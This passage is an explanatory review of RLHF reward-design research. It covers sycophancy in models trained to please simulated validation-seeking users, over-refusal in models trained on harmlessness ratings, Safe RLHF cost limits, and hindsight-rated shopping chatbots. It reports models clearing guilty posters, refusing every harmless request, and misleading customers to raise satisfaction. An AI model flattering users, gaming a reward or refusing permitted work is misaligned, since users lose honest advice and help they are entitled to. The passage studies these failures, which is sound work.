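No real people took part, and the descriptions made the two kinds of user easy to tell apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't tell what each user wants. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to please simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 percent. The trained models then answered 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and the researchers counted how often an answer said the poster was not in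 the wrong and named no fault. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

Before training, the model cleared 34 percent of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this share unchanged. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

The share of guilty posters that the trained models cleared rose almost as much among those who had asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who hadn't (13 points). The trained models distinguished guilty posters from innocent ones as well as before, but they cleared more of both.

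When users stated what they wanted during training, the model targeted them based on those wishes, much as in the earlier study. It cleared at least 96 percent of those who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with guilty posters who had other goals. An assistant with access to users' histories may have clues about what only some of them want, so a developer would need to check for both effects. Replacing the user's reaction with an AI judge's rating of the conversation didn't solve the problem either, probably because the judge could see how pleased the user was.

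These are simulations with small models, so they can't show how large the effects would be in a product. Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of them cleared more guilty posters who had asked for honesty than the models they were built from did, but they also differed from those models in other ways. The other person in each of these conflicts had no influence on the reward.

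### Training on judgments of harm

Training on judgments of harm caused the opposite problem. Early in Anthropic's work on its assistant, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, a model might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

The researchers thought the model declined too often because it had been trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Its harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were still typical. Declining is easier to learn than helping, and a model couldn't learn to decline well from comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

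Detailed instructions to annotators didn't prevent excessive refusals in an OpenAI experiment described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The annotators had worked with the company's safety policies for months, and their guidelines explained which requests a model should refuse and how. They rated four answers to each request from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the researchers' test.

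This happened because only about a third of the harmless requests came with a badly rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though the safety ratings made up only 1 percent of its training data. The researchers had to add refusals to the harmless requests by hand to get a usable model.

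In both cases, people may have judged each answer sensibly. But a model trained on those judgments could score well by refusing, and too few examples showed it when refusing was wrong.

### Replacing ratings with written rules

Developers have tried several remedies, which repair different faults.

| Remedy | Fault it repairs | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Annotators fill gaps in the instructions themselves, and the examples are unbalanced | The rules may be wrong |
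| Separate safety reward | Users' reactions leave out harm and punish valid refusals | Enough user approval can outweigh a harm |
| Limit on harm | A fixed exchange rate between help and harm favours one too much | Safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average |
| Feedback after the consequences | People can't foresee the results of an answer | The results may fall on someone else |

Mu and colleagues chose written rules. They split OpenAI's policy into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it refuses, complies or criticizes the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

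total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φ is one of these probabilities, and each *w* is a weight. A simple program sets the weights so that answers rank in the order the policy requires. The reward model is trained only on judgments of helpfulness. For the landlord's threatening letter, either complying or lecturing the landlord would lower the reward, so the best answer is a short, polite refusal. For the lawful notice, refusing would lower the reward.

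This needed far less human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 answers to check the language model's estimates, instead of having annotators rate four answers to each of several thousand requests. Rules are also quicker to correct than ratings. In one of their experiments, some annotators had favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference usually means collecting new ratings, while a developer can rewrite a rule and retrain the model.

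Researchers who didn't know which model had written which answer then compared three models.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, *a* and *b*, as 2ab/(a + b), which treats them as equally important. This equal weighting has a large effect on the ranking. Even the model trained without safety data ranks above the one trained on human safety ratings. If each point of unsafe answers counted five times as much as a point of over-refusal, the model trained on human ratings would rank above the one trained on written rules.

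The model trained on human ratings also did better on unsafe requests from WildChat, the public collection of chats. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, flagged 1.2 percent of its answers, compared with 4.8 percent for the model trained on rules and 14.3 percent for the one trained only on helpfulness. Compared with human ratings, the rules greatly reduced over-refusal with a small loss of safety. That seems a good tradeoff for a general assistant, but perhaps not for requests where one bad answer could be disastrous.

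Rules also can't determine what a good refusal is, because a developer could write a rule for more than one kind. OpenAI's policy was for the model to apologize briefly in most cases, while Anthropic's researchers had wanted a model that explains the problem and perhaps changes the user's mind.

### A price on harm or a limit

A developer who uses a separate safety reward, as in Meta's experiment, has to decide how much weight to give safety relative to everything else. If the total reward is *R* − ν*C*, where *R* is the reward for helpfulness, *C* is the cost of harm and ν is a fixed weight, a more harmful answer gets a higher total whenever its extra helpfulness reward exceeds ν times its extra cost. The weight ν plays the same role as *w* in the earlier formula, where *w* is how much a judge cares about the tenant.

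Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm instead. They train a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so a cost above zero means "unsafe". This supplies the boundary that comparisons alone leave out. The goal of training is then to

maximize the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

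where *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer and *d* sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, they turn it into

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ × J_C(θ)

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R is its average reward and J_C is its average cost plus *d*. The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harmful answers. It rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it, which gives helpfulness more weight.

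The researchers compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers in their tests fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. The limit doesn't account for the whole drop, because each round the researchers also added new requests to the training data that had provoked harmful answers.

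Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0 percent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 percent about safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they had to give one overall preference.

The limit is weak because it applies to an average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. If the first were a needless refusal to write the lawful notice and the second were the threatening letter, the refusal would offset the letter's harm and let the model pass.

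Their solution replaces *C* with max(C, 0), so that especially cautious answers can't offset unsafe ones. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit made the model no safer, while training with max(C, 0) reduced the number of unsafe answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes balancing reward against cost as a model answers, without retraining it.

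All these limits apply to predicted harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched the annotators' safe or unsafe labels on about 86 percent of test answers. If the annotators believe the landlord's invented statute, the cost model will probably learn to treat such letters as safe, and a stricter limit won't prevent them.

Meta's researchers suggest handling their chatbot's farewells in a similar way. A model would earn the Love reward only for answers that also score highly on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation.

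### Rating answers after the consequences

Rules and limits do little to prevent harm that nobody recognizes when judging an answer. To address this, Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbot on ratings made in hindsight. Using real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so they had a language model simulate the outcomes and rate the conversations.

The researchers scored the benefit to customers as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. When they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average benefit fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. When they trained it on ratings given after the judge had seen the outcome, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

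The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate to help. The simulation determines whether a television has 8K resolution independently of the chatbot's description, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Models trained on immediate ratings in the shop also became worse at general tests of truthfulness and related qualities, while those trained with hindsight did better.

A shop is an easy case because the researchers had a table of every product's features, whereas no such table exists for the effects of advice about a marriage or an eviction. A developer could simulate the tenant as well as the landlord, but would also have to tell the evaluator to count the harm to the tenant.
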